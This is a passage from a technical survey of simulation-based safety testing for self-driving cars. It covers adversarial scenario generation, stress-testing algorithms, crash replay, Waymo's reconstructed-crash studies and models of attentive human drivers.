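Random sampling can limit the estimated failure rate even when no run fails, which guided search can't do. If 1,000 random runs produce no failures, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that less than about 0.3% of the scenarios in the parameter space fail. Guided runs give no such limit because each run depends on the ones before it. If none of them fail, the car may be safe, or the search may have covered only the wrong part of the space. It therefore makes sense to reserve some runs for random sampling, even though it finds fewer faults.

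## Training other road users to cause failures

The searches in the previous section fix the pedestrian's behaviour before the run starts. If the algorithm sets her to start crossing when the car is 22 m away, she does so and keeps walking whether the car brakes or speeds up. A trained adversary chooses a new action at every time step, so it can make the pedestrian start to cross, wait when the car brakes and set off again as the car pulls away. No combination of start distance and walking speed can produce this behaviour.

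This makes the search much larger. The adversary in *Dynasto* is a car on a simulated two-lane motorway. At each step it can change lane left, change lane right, speed up, slow down or carry on. These five actions allow about 10²⁸ different sequences over a 40-step run. Testers therefore often use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually shifts towards those that earn higher rewards.

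Some other techniques also react during the run. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) describes a generative model that plans a new path for one hand-picked vehicle at every step, in response to what the ego vehicle just did. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) tests a physical car in virtual traffic that becomes more aggressive if the car copes well.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way a system can fail. It treats the search as a Markov decision process, a series of choices in which the next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) applies the method to a prototype system that warns pilots of mid-air collisions. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) gives an example with a pedestrian at a crossing.

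- **State:** the positions and speeds of the car and the pedestrian. The car starts 35 m from the crossing at 40 km/h, and the pedestrian starts 2 m away, walking at 1 m/s.
- **Action:** how the pedestrian moves next, and how wrong the car's sensor readings of her are.
- **Transition:** the simulator applies the action, lets the driving system respond and returns the next state.
- **Reward:** a score that depends on whether the run has reached a failure.

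| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| The run reaches a failure | 0 |
| Time runs out without a failure | −α − β × final distance between car and pedestrian |
| Any other step | −(how unlikely the action was) |

In a later experiment with the same reward, α was 10,000 and β was 1,000, so almost any collision scores better than a miss. The distance term helps early in training, before the adversary has caused a collision, by giving closer misses a better score.

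The likelihood term determines which collision the adversary learns to cause. The recommended penalty for an action is the negative logarithm of its probability. Logarithms add where probabilities multiply, so the penalties for a run add up to the negative logarithm of the whole sequence's probability. Suppose the adversary can cause a collision either by making the pedestrian sprint into the side of the car, which takes five actions with a probability of 1 in 100 each, or by making the sensors misplace her slightly for five steps, with a probability of 1 in 10 each. The penalties are 5 × ln 100 ≈ 23 and 5 × ln 10 ≈ 11.5, so training favors the sensor error, which is 100,000 times as likely. Without the likelihood term, both collisions would score zero, and training would not move the adversary from the sprint to the sensor error.

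Koren and colleagues point out that finding the most likely failure puts an upper limit on the probability of every other failure. This limit applies to each sequence of events separately, not to the overall failure rate, which could be far higher. Ten thousand slightly less likely sequences could together be almost 10,000 times as likely as the most likely one. The limit also holds only if the model of how pedestrians behave is accurate and the search has found the most likely failure overall, rather than one that is only more likely than similar failures.

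Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, found that deep reinforcement learning used fewer simulator runs than a tree search and found failures that were more likely to occur. Lee also describes a version of adaptive stress testing that looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another. A developer could use it to find what a software update has made worse.

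### Steering recorded traffic towards a crash

Adaptive stress testing needs a probability for every action, and in the pedestrian example a simple formula provides it. Later methods instead learn from recorded traffic which movements are likely. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) presented STRIVE, an influential example. STRIVE changes an 8 s recording as follows.

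1. A neural network trained on real traffic describes each vehicle's possible future by a short list of numbers. It can turn any such list into a path and estimate how likely the list is.
2. The algorithm keeps the first 2 s of the recording and adjusts the numbers for the remaining 6 s, so that some vehicle comes close to the ego vehicle. Unlikely numbers cost points. No one picks the attacker in advance.
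3. The planner under test drives through the changed scene, and the algorithm uses the result to adjust the numbers again.
4. If there is a collision, a second search keeps the other vehicles' paths and looks for a path on which the ego vehicle would have avoided it. If it finds none, the algorithm discards the scenario.

A simple rule-based planner collided in 27.4% of the changed scenes, compared with 1.2% of the originals. To see what the traffic model contributed, Rempe and colleagues also ran the attack without it, against a replay of the recorded car. Without the model, the attacking vehicles accelerated twice as hard on average and left the drivable area more often.

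The training data contained no collisions, however, so the network gave them a very low probability, and a strong likelihood penalty made them hard to produce. Rempe and colleagues therefore reduced the penalty almost to zero for whichever vehicle was closest to hitting the ego vehicle. That vehicle still had to move like a real car, but the traffic model constrained its decisions much less than those of the vehicles around it.

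STRIVE takes minutes per scene, which is too slow for training a driving system on millions of runs. *CAT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), short for closed-loop adversarial training, cuts this to about three seconds. It takes 32 likely paths for one other vehicle from a motion-prediction model and compares them with the ego vehicle's last five drives through the scene. It then multiplies each path's probability by the chance that it leads to a collision, and uses the path with the highest product. For example, a path with a probability of 5% that hits the ego vehicle in four of the five drives scores 0.04, so *CAT* chooses it over a path with a probability of 1% that hits in all five, which scores 0.01.

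This method adjusts the attacking vehicle's path between runs, but during each run the vehicle follows a fixed path whatever the ego vehicle does. Even so, the attacks caused a crash in 69% of 100 test scenes against a trained driving policy, about the same as STRIVE's 66%.

### Language models that propose the danger

A traffic model mostly produces variations on movements in its training data. Language models can also draw on written knowledge, such as traffic law and accident reports. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 91 studies of generative models, most of them about producing or altering scenarios. One common limitation was poor performance on situations that are rare in the training data, which makes the models less useful for testing rare events.

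Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe ScenGE, which works in two stages. First, a language model receives a harmless scene, such as a car driving round a corner, and relevant entries from a library of 27 driving regulations, 100 driving-test questions and 14 typical ways in which crashes begin. The model proposes one dangerous road user, such as a pedestrian behind a parked truck, and ScenGE puts that road user's type, position and behaviour into a template written in Scenic. CARLA can then run the scenario.

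The second stage adds ten background vehicles and selects the four that most influence the encounter. An optimiser changes part of their paths to bring them closer to the ego vehicle and block its view of the danger, while keeping their motion smooth. In the final run, the four vehicles follow these scripted paths.

Liu and colleagues tested three fairly simple driving policies, trained by reinforcement learning, on 800 scenarios from each of six methods. The policies collided in 82.0% of ScenGE's scenarios, 75.1% of those from ChatScene, an earlier language-model method, and 40% to 49% of those from four older methods. The paper's headline improvement of 31.96 percentage points compares ScenGE with the average of the other five methods. Its lead over ChatScene alone is 7 points, which is still unlikely to be due to chance.

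LMDrive, a stronger driving system, had much less trouble. It scored 87.7 on routes without other traffic and 80.4 (with a spread of about 5 points) in the full ScenGE scenarios. The high collision rates therefore partly reflect how weak the three simpler policies were.

Liu and colleagues also recreated two of the scenarios with a real car on a closed road, 15 times each. The car reacted too late to a hidden pedestrian in 11 runs and failed to avoid a scooter during a left turn in nine. These results show that the two situations can cause a real driving system to fail, but they give little evidence about the other 798 scenarios.

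In *SPHINX*, Do, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue that general notions of danger drawn from a language model may not match the weaknesses of a particular car. A search can treat two crashes as the same even though one car detected the hazard late and the other detected it but failed to select a steering direction. SPHINX therefore starts by recording which parts of the camera image influenced the driving model's decision, how uncertain the model was and how abruptly its commands changed between frames. A vision-language model uses these records to diagnose a weakness, and a language model writes new scenarios that target it. The developer then retrains the driving model on those scenarios and repeats the cycle.

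In one example from SPHINX, a car drives the wrong way towards the ego vehicle. The original model kept accelerating gently and braked only in the last frame shown, though the other car had been visible for some time. SPHINX classified the failure as hesitation, so it generated scenarios that rewarded early braking.

Other recent tools combine these ideas. *KG-ASG* (2026) chooses the type of collision and the attacking vehicles before it generates any movement. *PCASim* (2026) generates scenarios from a text prompt and adds the best ones to a library.

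### Which failures count

An adversary with enough freedom can hit almost any car, so such a collision may prove little. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) used adaptive stress testing to find 25 failures at a crossing with two cars and two pedestrians. In all 25, a pedestrian caused the failure by moving too close to the leading car, typically after it had stopped well short of the crossing. The likelihood term did not prevent this, because a pedestrian can walk towards a stationary car without taking any very unlikely action.

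Testers use several criteria to decide which failures are useful. The simplest is whether any driver could have avoided the crash. STRIVE applies this test in its second search, which found a way to avoid 86.8% of the rule-based planner's collisions.

That search has the benefit of hindsight, though, because it uses the attacker's whole path from the start. In the pedestrian example, a car at 50 km/h cannot stop for someone who steps out 18 m ahead. A car that had already slowed to 40 km/h would need only 14.4 m, so the search would classify the crash as avoidable. That is fair if she was standing in view at the kerb, but not if she came from behind a van. A stricter test would let the ego vehicle depart from its original path only after the danger became visible.

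A second criterion is fault. Responsibility-sensitive safety is a set of formal driving rules under which no collisions occur if everyone obeys them. If there is a collision, the road user who broke the rules is responsible. One of the rules sets the minimum gap to a vehicle ahead:

safe gap = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² ÷ 2b₁ − v₂² ÷ 2b₂.

Here v₁ is the speed of the following car, ρ its response time, a its maximum acceleration during that time and b₁ the minimum braking it must then apply. The car ahead travels at v₂ and brakes at no more than b₂. If both travel at 50 km/h, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 1 m/s², b₁ = 7 m/s² and b₂ = 8 m/s², the safe gap is 9.8 m. Suppose another car moves into the lane at the same speed and brakes hard, and the ego vehicle hits it from behind. If the other car moved in 6 m ahead, it is at fault. If it left 15 m, the ego vehicle is at fault because it had room to respond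 properly.

Corso and colleagues built these rules into the reward, so that a collision counted only if the car had responded improperly. In a test with one pedestrian, the ordinary reward mostly produced collisions in which the car was not at fault, such as a pedestrian walking into its side as it passed. With the new reward, in most collisions the car had behaved improperly for more than a quarter of the run. In one collision, the car never stopped for a pedestrian in front of it because of errors in its sensor readings.

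They also tried a simpler remedy on the crossing with two cars, rewarding failures that differed from earlier ones. This produced 25 failures, ten of which were no longer caused by the pedestrian. In four of those ten, the leading car braked too little, and in the other six, the second car followed too closely.

Plausibility is harder to check. STRIVE and CAT measure it by how likely a movement is under a model of recorded traffic, while ScenGE uses human ratings. Thirty licensed drivers watched 40 videos of its scenarios and rated their plausibility at 4.77 out of 5 on average. They apparently rated no ordinary or deliberately absurd scenes for comparison, so it is unclear how much the high score means. Drivers can also find a situation believable without knowing how often it happens.

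It also helps if the tester can explain the failure. When Rempe and colleagues grouped STRIVE's collisions by type, most head-on crashes and most crashes from behind occurred under every planner setting they tried. The planner could not change lanes, so tuning could not prevent these crashes. SPHINX's explanations come from the driving model itself. When Do and colleagues covered the image regions that SPHINX had marked as important, the steering changed. It hardly changed when they covered random patches. This supports the explanations, although the check used a single sequence of 13 frames.

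### How filters change the count

The effect of these criteria varies enormously between studies. The table shows how many of every 100 failures remained after a single filter.

| Source of the failures | Filter | Remaining per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| STRIVE against a rule-based planner | Avoidable | 87 |
| STRIVE against a replayed car | Avoidable | 82 |
| Adaptive stress testing, ordinary reward | Not caused by a pedestrian | 0 |
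| Adaptive stress testing, reward for variety | Not caused by a pedestrian | 40 |

*Dynasto* applies its filter both during and after the search. The filter treats a collision as invalid if the adversary cut in or braked while too close to the ego vehicle, or accelerated towards it from behind. The adversary receives a large bonus for a valid collision and a penalty for an invalid one. After training, an evolutionary search replays the adversary's successful attacks from different starting positions and speeds.

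The experiments used two simple driving policies in a two-dimensional simulator, with one other car and 4,000 test runs per method. An adversary that earned the same reward for every collision found fewer valid failures than an evolutionary search that fixed all its actions in advance. When the reward depended on validity, the adversary found more than the evolutionary search, and the full method found 60% to 70% more than that. Counting only valid failures can therefore rank methods differently from counting all collisions. The paper does not report how many collisions the filter rejected, so the size of this effect is unknown. About 200 distinct valid failures per policy fell into about 12 patterns, such as failing to brake for a slowing car.

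Whether a failure counts as valid depends on the numbers in the rule. *Dynasto* assumes that the ego vehicle reacts in 0.2 s, that both cars can brake at 5 m/s² and that they should stay at least 5 m apart. At 90 km/h, the required gap between two cars at equal speed is then only 10 m. If the car in front braked fully, a human driver with a reaction time of 1 s would need 25 m. A fast machine could therefore have avoided any valid failure, but even a careful human driver probably could not have avoided many of them.

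### What strict filters throw away

Filtering out unavoidable crashes saves engineers' time, and it also matters for training because such crashes teach a driving system only to stay away from other traffic. Zhang and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained a policy against crude attacks that followed fixed rules. The policy crashed less often but completed only 62% of its route on average, compared with 73% after training on ordinary recordings.

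The argument against filtering these searches with a model of recorded traffic is that testers run them to find events that recordings don't contain. Such a filter will tend to reject a driver going the wrong way on a motorway, because its training data contains few or no examples. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) calls this a recurring tension: a search that aims only at crashes can produce unrealistic behaviour, while strict realism can make the attacks less effective.

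SPHINX has a rule filter meant to exclude scenarios in which other traffic breaks the law so badly that no driver could avoid a crash. Do and colleagues give the example of a car forced to drive the wrong way into oncoming traffic. Yet wrong-way drivers are one of their five test categories, and after retraining, the four driving models passed between 81% and 93% of those tests. Most of the crashes were evidently avoidable, so a filter that removed every wrong-way driver would have hidden a weakness that training could fix.

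Filters based on fault can also miss failures. If the ego vehicle brakes hard for no reason and a car that is speeding up behind hits it, *Dynasto* assigns fault to the car behind and discards the run, along with the evidence of unnecessary braking. Real road users also make mistakes, so a car that avoids only the crashes it would be blamed for will still have many others.

It therefore seems better to label crashes by the criteria than to delete every crash that fails them. Unavoidable crashes can be deleted if the test for avoidability is sound. An avoidable crash involving a very unlikely attacker is still worth an engineer's attention, although it should count for little in an estimate of the failure rate.

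### Whether retraining helps on new scenarios

If a search has found real weaknesses, training on its scenarios should improve driving in situations not included in the training. Rempe and colleagues tested this by retuning their planner's settings. Zhang and colleagues tested it by training a new policy against attacks that adapted to that policy. Both groups tested on separate scenes.

| Method | Test scenes | Crash rate without adversarial scenarios | Crash rate with them |
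|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | Adversarial | 68.6% | 51.4% |
| STRIVE | Ordinary | 4.6% | 6.0% |
| CAT | Adversarial | 43.3% | 28.2% |
| CAT | Ordinary | 19.9% | 13.4% |

Both methods helped on adversarial scenes, but STRIVE made ordinary driving slightly worse. The planner used one group of settings for all situations, and settings that suited emergencies were too aggressive for normal traffic. Rempe and colleagues then added a second group for emergencies and a network that switched between the two. With these additions, the crash rates were 54.3% on adversarial scenes and 4.6% on ordinary ones.

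CAT's result is more convincing than STRIVE's because Zhang and colleagues generated new attacks against the retrained policy. STRIVE's test scenes came from attacks on the original settings, so almost any change of settings might have avoided some of them. Training against attacks CAT had prepared in advance worked less well, with crash rates of 37.0% on adversarial scenes and 17.2% on ordinary ones. But even the best policy crashed in 13% of ordinary 9-second scenes, so it is unclear whether a system good enough for public roads would gain as much.

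For ScenGE, Liu and colleagues retrained one policy on eight of the ten routes for each situation and tested it on the other two. It crashed in 3.1% of the test scenes, compared with 4.3% after training on ChatScene's scenarios and 14% to 22% with the older methods. If the test used all 160 scenes on those routes, it crashed five times, compared with seven for ChatScene, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The low rate also suggests that a crash was avoidable in most of these situations. On recorded street images, the policy's path was 21.7% closer to the human driver's after retraining, but this is only an open-loop measure.

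Do and colleagues report the largest gains. The table gives the share of test scenarios that each driving model completed without a collision or other infraction, before and after retraining with each method. LLM-Attacker is another method that uses language models to choose and guide the attacking vehicles.

| Driving model | Before | ChatScene | LLM-Attacker | SPHINX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 22.1% | 41.9% | 57.5% | 85.7% |
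| TransFuser | 31.0% | 49.8% | 65.3% | 88.3% |
| TCP | 37.1% | 54.4% | 70.1% | 93.4% |
| RAP-ResNet | 30.8% | 52.9% | 68.2% | 92.1% |

The lead is large and appears for all four models, which range from a small 2016 network to a recent planner. However, the test set pooled critical scenarios from all three methods, so each retrained model was tested partly on the kind of scenario it had trained on. How much this favoured SPHINX depends on how many of the scenarios SPHINX generated. A fairer comparison would test each model on critical scenarios from only the other two methods, and on ordinary traffic to check that retraining had not made its everyday driving worse.

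## Replaying recorded near-misses and crashes

Replay starts from a real crash or near-miss, so the scenario is clearly plausible. A tester rebuilds the event in a simulator, puts the software under test in the original driver's place and runs it again. It is hard to decide how the other road users should behave once the software does something the original driver did not.

### From a takeover to a test

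Suppose a robotaxi is on a test drive at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps out 25 m ahead. The car starts to brake after 0.8 s and stops 10 cm from her path. A developer can turn this near miss into a test.

1. A program searches the driving logs for signs of trouble, such as hard braking, a very short time to collision or a human takeover, and flags this stop.
2. From the recorded sensor data, the program works out where every road user was at each moment and places them on a map.
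3. The tester puts the new software in control several seconds before the pedestrian steps out, so that it settles at the speed it would normally choose.
4. The simulator runs the scene. In the simplest version, everyone except the ego vehicle repeats their recorded movements.
5. The oracle checks for a collision. If there is one, the tester compares its severity with that of the original event.

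When a human driver takes over, engineers have to simulate what the software would have done, because the log shows only what the human did. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2022) reports 47 contacts between Waymo's cars and other road users or objects over 6.1 million miles in 2019. Of these, 18 physically happened and 29 occurred in simulations of what the car would have hit without human help.

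Hard braking and takeovers reveal only the dangers that the car or a person detected. If a robotaxi passes 30 cm from a cyclist it never detected, its log shows a smooth drive. The developer needs a second program that examines the recording independently to find this event. Waymo uses an AI system called the Critic to look for bad driving in simulation and in the millions of miles its cars drive each week.

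Waymo adds suitable events to a library of thousands of conflicts, which also draws on human crash records and recordings of ordinary drivers. *Collision Avoidance Testing*, by Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, describes how Waymo uses such conflicts to test emergency manoeuvres against a model of human behaviour.

Replay provides good evidence about whether new software handles an event that the old software handled badly, but it can't test software on events that no fleet has encountered. In the earlier example with 10,000 kinds of rare situation, a fleet would not have encountered about 400 of them after 200 million miles, roughly the distance Waymo has driven without a human at the wheel.

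### When the recorded traffic cannot react

Suppose another car was following the robotaxi at the same speed, 12 m behind. Its driver braked 0.7 s after the robotaxi did, equally hard, and stopped 2.3 m behind it. The developer then improves the software so that it reacts to the pedestrian in 0.5 s instead of 0.8 s. In the replay, the robotaxi stops 4.2 m earlier, well short of the pedestrian. The following car still brakes when it did in the recording, so it hits the back of the robotaxi at about 19 km/h.

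A real driver would have seen the brake lights 0.3 s sooner and again stopped 2.3 m behind. The replay therefore shows a crash even though the change was an improvement. Waymo's August 2026 account of its methods describes replayed traffic as "completely indifferent to your actions".

The same flaw can hide a failure. Suppose a driver in the next lane braked to let the ego vehicle merge. New software might start the merge two seconds later, into a smaller gap. The recorded driver still makes room, although a real one might have given up waiting and accelerated.

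One simple remedy is to ignore every collision in which a replayed vehicle hits the ego vehicle from behind. This removes the false crash in the example, but it also hides cases in which the software brakes hard for no reason. Another remedy is to trust a replay only while the ego vehicle stays close to its recorded position. This is awkward for testing a fix, because a fix is supposed to change what the vehicle does.

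### Traffic that reacts

The alternative is to let the other road users respond. A common choice for following vehicles is the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed v and the gap s to the vehicle ahead:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v ÷ v₀)⁴ − (s* ÷ s)²], where s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv ÷ (2√(ab)).

Here v₀ is the driver's desired speed, s* is the desired gap and Δv is the speed at which the gap is closing. The driver's other parameters are the smallest acceptable gap s₀, the preferred time gap T, the maximum acceleration a and the comfortable braking b. When the robotaxi brakes earlier, Δv rises earlier, so the follower brakes earlier too.

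This rule can also change the scene too early. With v = v₀ = 50 km/h, s₀ = 2 m, T = 1 s and a = 1.5 m/s², the desired gap is 15.9 m. The follower in the example is only 12 m behind, so the rule makes it brake at 2.6 m/s² before the pedestrian has moved. This removes the tailgating that was part of the danger. A tester can fit the values to the recorded driver, but the basic rule still doesn't model reaction delay or distractions such as looking at a phone.

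Waymax, an open-source simulator from Waymo, lets researchers compare these options. It represents recorded scenes as boxes moving on a map, without camera images. The other road users can replay their recorded paths or follow either the Intelligent Driver Model or a learned model. Learned models imitate driving in large collections of recordings, so the simulated drivers can include some who follow closely or brake late.

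Waymo's Sim Agents challenge scores the realism of learned models. Each model receives about a second of a recorded scene and simulates the next eight seconds 32 times. The scoring program measures features such as speed, distance to other road users, collisions and departures from the road. For each feature, it estimates how probable the recorded values are, given the spread of values across the 32 simulations. If a car in the recording stopped 3 m behind another, the model scores well on distance if half its simulations show about that gap, and poorly if only one does. The program then combines the feature scores into one number.

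A good score shows that the model reproduces ordinary traffic, but replay testing also depends on rare behavior and on how people would react if the ego vehicle acted differently. If one driver in 1,000 fails to notice brake lights, there is a 97% chance that 32 realistic versions of a scene include no such driver, so a model that omits these drivers would score almost as well as one that includes them at the right rate. The recordings also show only how people reacted to what the ego vehicle actually did. Rahmani and colleagues call the missing property "counterfactual validity under intervention" and list it among the requirements that earlier surveys of traffic simulation did not fully address.

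### Ten years of fatal crashes in Chandler

A fleet's own logs contain few severe crashes, so developers also reconstruct crashes between human drivers. The best-known study of this kind, from Waymo, is *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021). The researchers began with all 107 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, a city in Waymo's service area. They obtained records for 92 and reconstructed 91. They then excluded roads with a speed limit above 45 mph, places that Waymo's map did not cover, and roles that a car or light truck could not fill, which left 72 crashes.

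In each crash, the researchers distinguished the initiator, who made the first unexpected move, from the responder, who had to react to it. They replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's driving system, the Waymo Driver, for a total of 91 simulations.

Waymo's employees set the rules for selecting crashes, but they started from every fatal crash in a decade, so they had little opportunity to pick convenient ones. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing who the client was or what the work was for. Waymo then ran the simulations with its own simulator and software.

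Replacing the driver in a recorded crash can change when the vehicles reach the point of collision. For example, the original driver might have approached a junction at 65 mph in a 45 mph zone and hit a crossing car. A Waymo driving at 45 mph from the same spot 200 m away would arrive 3 s later, after the crossing car had gone, and would get credit for avoiding a crash it never faced. Scanlon and colleagues therefore shifted the Waymo's start so that the two vehicles would meet if neither reacted. They also assumed that the other driver took no evasive action. In most crashes at junctions, this makes the test harder than reality, since real drivers often brake or swerve before an impact.

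| Role of the Waymo Driver | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | Crash unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The four less severe ones were all at junctions.

The perfect result for initiators is less impressive than it looks because many human initiators had run a red light, lost control or failed to give way. A program that obeys traffic lights and stays in its lane avoids starting most such crashes. The result is weak evidence about whether the Waymo Driver would start crashes of its own for reasons that do not affect humans.

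The responder result is more informative. In 20 of the 39 cases, the car avoided the crash through ordinary driving, for example by slowing early for a vehicle that was edging into a junction. In another 16, it needed emergency braking or steering, and it avoided a collision in 12 of them. Overall it avoided 82% of the crashes, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 91%. The interval would be wider if it included reconstruction errors, which Scanlon and colleagues did not model.

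Their sample also contains only situations in which a human failed. Suppose two equally safe drivers each crash in one dangerous encounter in 1,000, purely by chance. If the second driver faced the situations in which the first crashed, she would avoid 99.9% of those crashes, and the first driver would do just as well with hers. Avoiding other people's crashes therefore doesn't show that a driver is safer. The comparison must also include the encounters that humans got through safely, because the software might have crashed in some of them. Scanlon and colleagues warn that their results are not a comprehensive estimate of the system's effect on safety.

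### Turning crash reports into scenarios

Crashes involving automated vehicles are a better source of failures that human drivers don't have. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report these crashes since 2021. In *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, Parashar and Fan (2026) tried to turn the reports into simulated tests automatically.

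Parashar and Fan started with 2,295 crashes. Companies had blacked out the description in 384 of them, and most of the rest involved movements that were either hard to reproduce in the simulator, such as reversing, or not specified in the report. They kept the 235 crashes in which both vehicles were going straight or turning. Of these, 214 happened at junctions and only nine in work zones.

A program sorted the 235 crashes into 20 groups, and the language model GPT-5.2 wrote one scenario for each. The model first wrote a short account of a typical crash, then turned it into starting positions, speeds and driving styles. If the test car got through safely, the model adjusted the scenario once to make it more dangerous. The change reduced the smallest gap between the vehicles in 14 of 16 cases.

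In 17 of the 20 scenarios, the road type, the vehicles' movements and the presence or absence of a work zone matched the group, which is a loose standard. The scenarios are new tests inspired by crash reports rather than reconstructions, because the language model generated a plausible crash when the records in a group contained no useful information about one. It also changed details to suit the simulator, where the other car could follow a path normally, brake suddenly, or accelerate and then brake.

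Parashar and Fan tested a car driven by the Intelligent Driver Model in MetaDrive, a fairly simple simulator. The car collided in four scenarios before any adjustment. All four contained a work zone, one of them by mistake, and Parashar and Fan note that the car reacted less to traffic cones than to vehicles. A test with a single row of cones would also have found this weakness. The tool may be more useful for supplying starting scenarios to the search algorithms described earlier, which Parashar and Fan suggest as a next step.

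### Comparing the car with an attentive human

When a simulated car fails to avoid a crash, the tester has to decide whether a good human driver would have avoided it. Comparing the car with the driver in the original crash is too lenient a test, since that driver may have been drunk or asleep. Developers therefore compare it with a computer model of an attentive human driver.

Waymo's earlier model is called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". It estimates a driver's response time from how quickly the evidence of danger builds up, so the simulated driver responds faster to a car that suddenly swerves across the road than to one that drifts slowly. People mark by hand when the evidence begins and when it becomes clear, and a statistical model fitted to real crashes and near misses predicts the response time from these times. The simulated driver then brakes at up to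 8.3 m/s², with or without swerving.

In the 2022 study, Scanlon and colleagues applied NIEON to the 16 Chandler conflicts that required emergency action. The engineering society SAE published it in April 2026.

| Result in 16 conflicts | Waymo Driver | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Crash avoided | 12 | 10 |
| Crash less severe | 4 | 5 |
| Crash no less severe | 0 | 1 |
| Serious injury risk removed | 93% | 84% |

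A difference of two crashes in 16 could easily be chance. The Waymo Driver's lower injury risk in all six crashes that NIEON failed to avoid is stronger evidence of an advantage. In three of them, the simulated human had not begun to brake or swerve before the impact. But all six involved a vehicle turning left across the car's path, so they are evidence for only one kind of situation. The size of the advantage depends mainly on the human response times assumed in the model.

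NIEON also starts with the Waymo's speed and position at the moment the conflict begins. This isolates the emergency reaction, but the simulated human never approaches more slowly than the Waymo did. In one Chandler crash, the real driver was driving just below the speed limit. NIEON started at the Waymo's speed, which was exactly the limit, and had a slightly worse crash than the real driver. Scanlon and colleagues state that the model does not cover precautions such as slowing down where something blocks the view.

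### The Reference Driver

In June 2026 Waymo announced a successor, the Reference Driver, which it developed with Delft University of Technology. The research appeared in *Nature Communications* as *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026). Four of its seven authors work at Waymo.

NIEON mainly predicts when a person reacts, while the Reference Driver also simulates how the person chooses what to do at each time step. The Reference Driver is based on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which people act to keep surprise low.

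1. It estimates the other vehicle's position and speed from how large the vehicle looks and how fast its image is growing. Growth below a threshold goes unnoticed, as it does for human eyes.
2. It generates many possible paths for the other vehicle. Legal behaviour gets more weight, unless the vehicle is already breaking a rule.
3. It measures how badly the current driving plan fits these paths and adds the result to a running total of surprise.
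4. Once the total reaches a threshold, it compares a limited number of new plans, with braking, swerving or both, and picks the best it finds. Until then, it keeps to the old plan.

In one example, two cars travel at 54 km/h, 1.5 s apart, and the one in front brakes hard. The simulated driver needs 0.6 s to perceive this, another 0.6 s for enough surprise to build up and 0.2 s to move a foot to the brake, for a response time of 1.4 s.

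Schumann and colleagues tuned the model by hand on two situations, a car braking ahead and an oncoming car swerving into the lane. They then tested it without further tuning on a third, a car turning into the road without giving way. The third situation matters because a model with many adjustable values can fit almost anything it was tuned on.

The model also reproduces human failures. When the oncoming car headed straight for the driver, most of the 20 or so people who faced this situation in a driving simulator crashed, and the model crashed in 82% of its runs. When Schumann and colleagues let the model compare ten times as many plans, its crash rate fell to 52%. Because this one setting can change the crash rate by 30 percentage points, anyone who uses the model as a benchmark for a car needs to justify the setting they choose.

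Waymo presents the Reference Driver as a benchmark for a careful and competent driver, but the published comparisons mostly show that it behaves like the typical participant in these experiments. In a situation where most people crash, a driver who matches the typical participant is not necessarily careful.

Waymo (2026) also says that the model needs no manual annotation and can show how a competent driver anticipates and avoids danger. This would fill the gap that NIEON left. But each of the three published situations begins with an abrupt move by another vehicle, and none involves a pedestrian. Schumann and colleagues also programmed the relevant traffic rules separately for each situation. An earlier model in the same line of research dealt with blocked views, so the approach may well extend to them, but the three situations don't test that.

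### The Santa Monica crash

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo without passengers hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), it was about 8:30 in the morning and the road was dry. Five cars were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth car, went round its front and crossed quickly behind a large SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone. It braked but struck her with its front right side, and she reported minor injuries.

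Five days later, Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) gave the impact speed as under 6 mph. It cited a peer-reviewed model's estimate that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo said this demonstrated the safety benefit of its system.

The statement does not name the model or give its response time, but the figures allow a rough check. Suppose the modelled human reacts in 1 s, and both the human and the car brake at 8.3 m/s², the limit in NIEON. The human would then hit the girl at 14 mph if she came into view about 8.7 m ahead. To slow to 6 mph over the same distance, the car must have started braking about a quarter of a second sooner, which is plausible for a computer.

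The calculation also shows what happens if the driver approaches more slowly and the girl appears at the same distance.

| Approach speed | Human who reacts in 1 s | Car that reacts in 0.75 s |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | Hits her at 14 mph | Hits her at 6 mph |
| 15 mph | Hits her at 8 mph | Stops 1 m short |
| 12 mph | Stops 1.6 m short | Stops 3 m short |

Slowing by 2 mph helps the human almost as much as the computer's faster reaction would, and slowing by 5 mph prevents the crash. A slightly slower car might have missed the girl even without stopping, because she was crossing from its left and had almost cleared its path.

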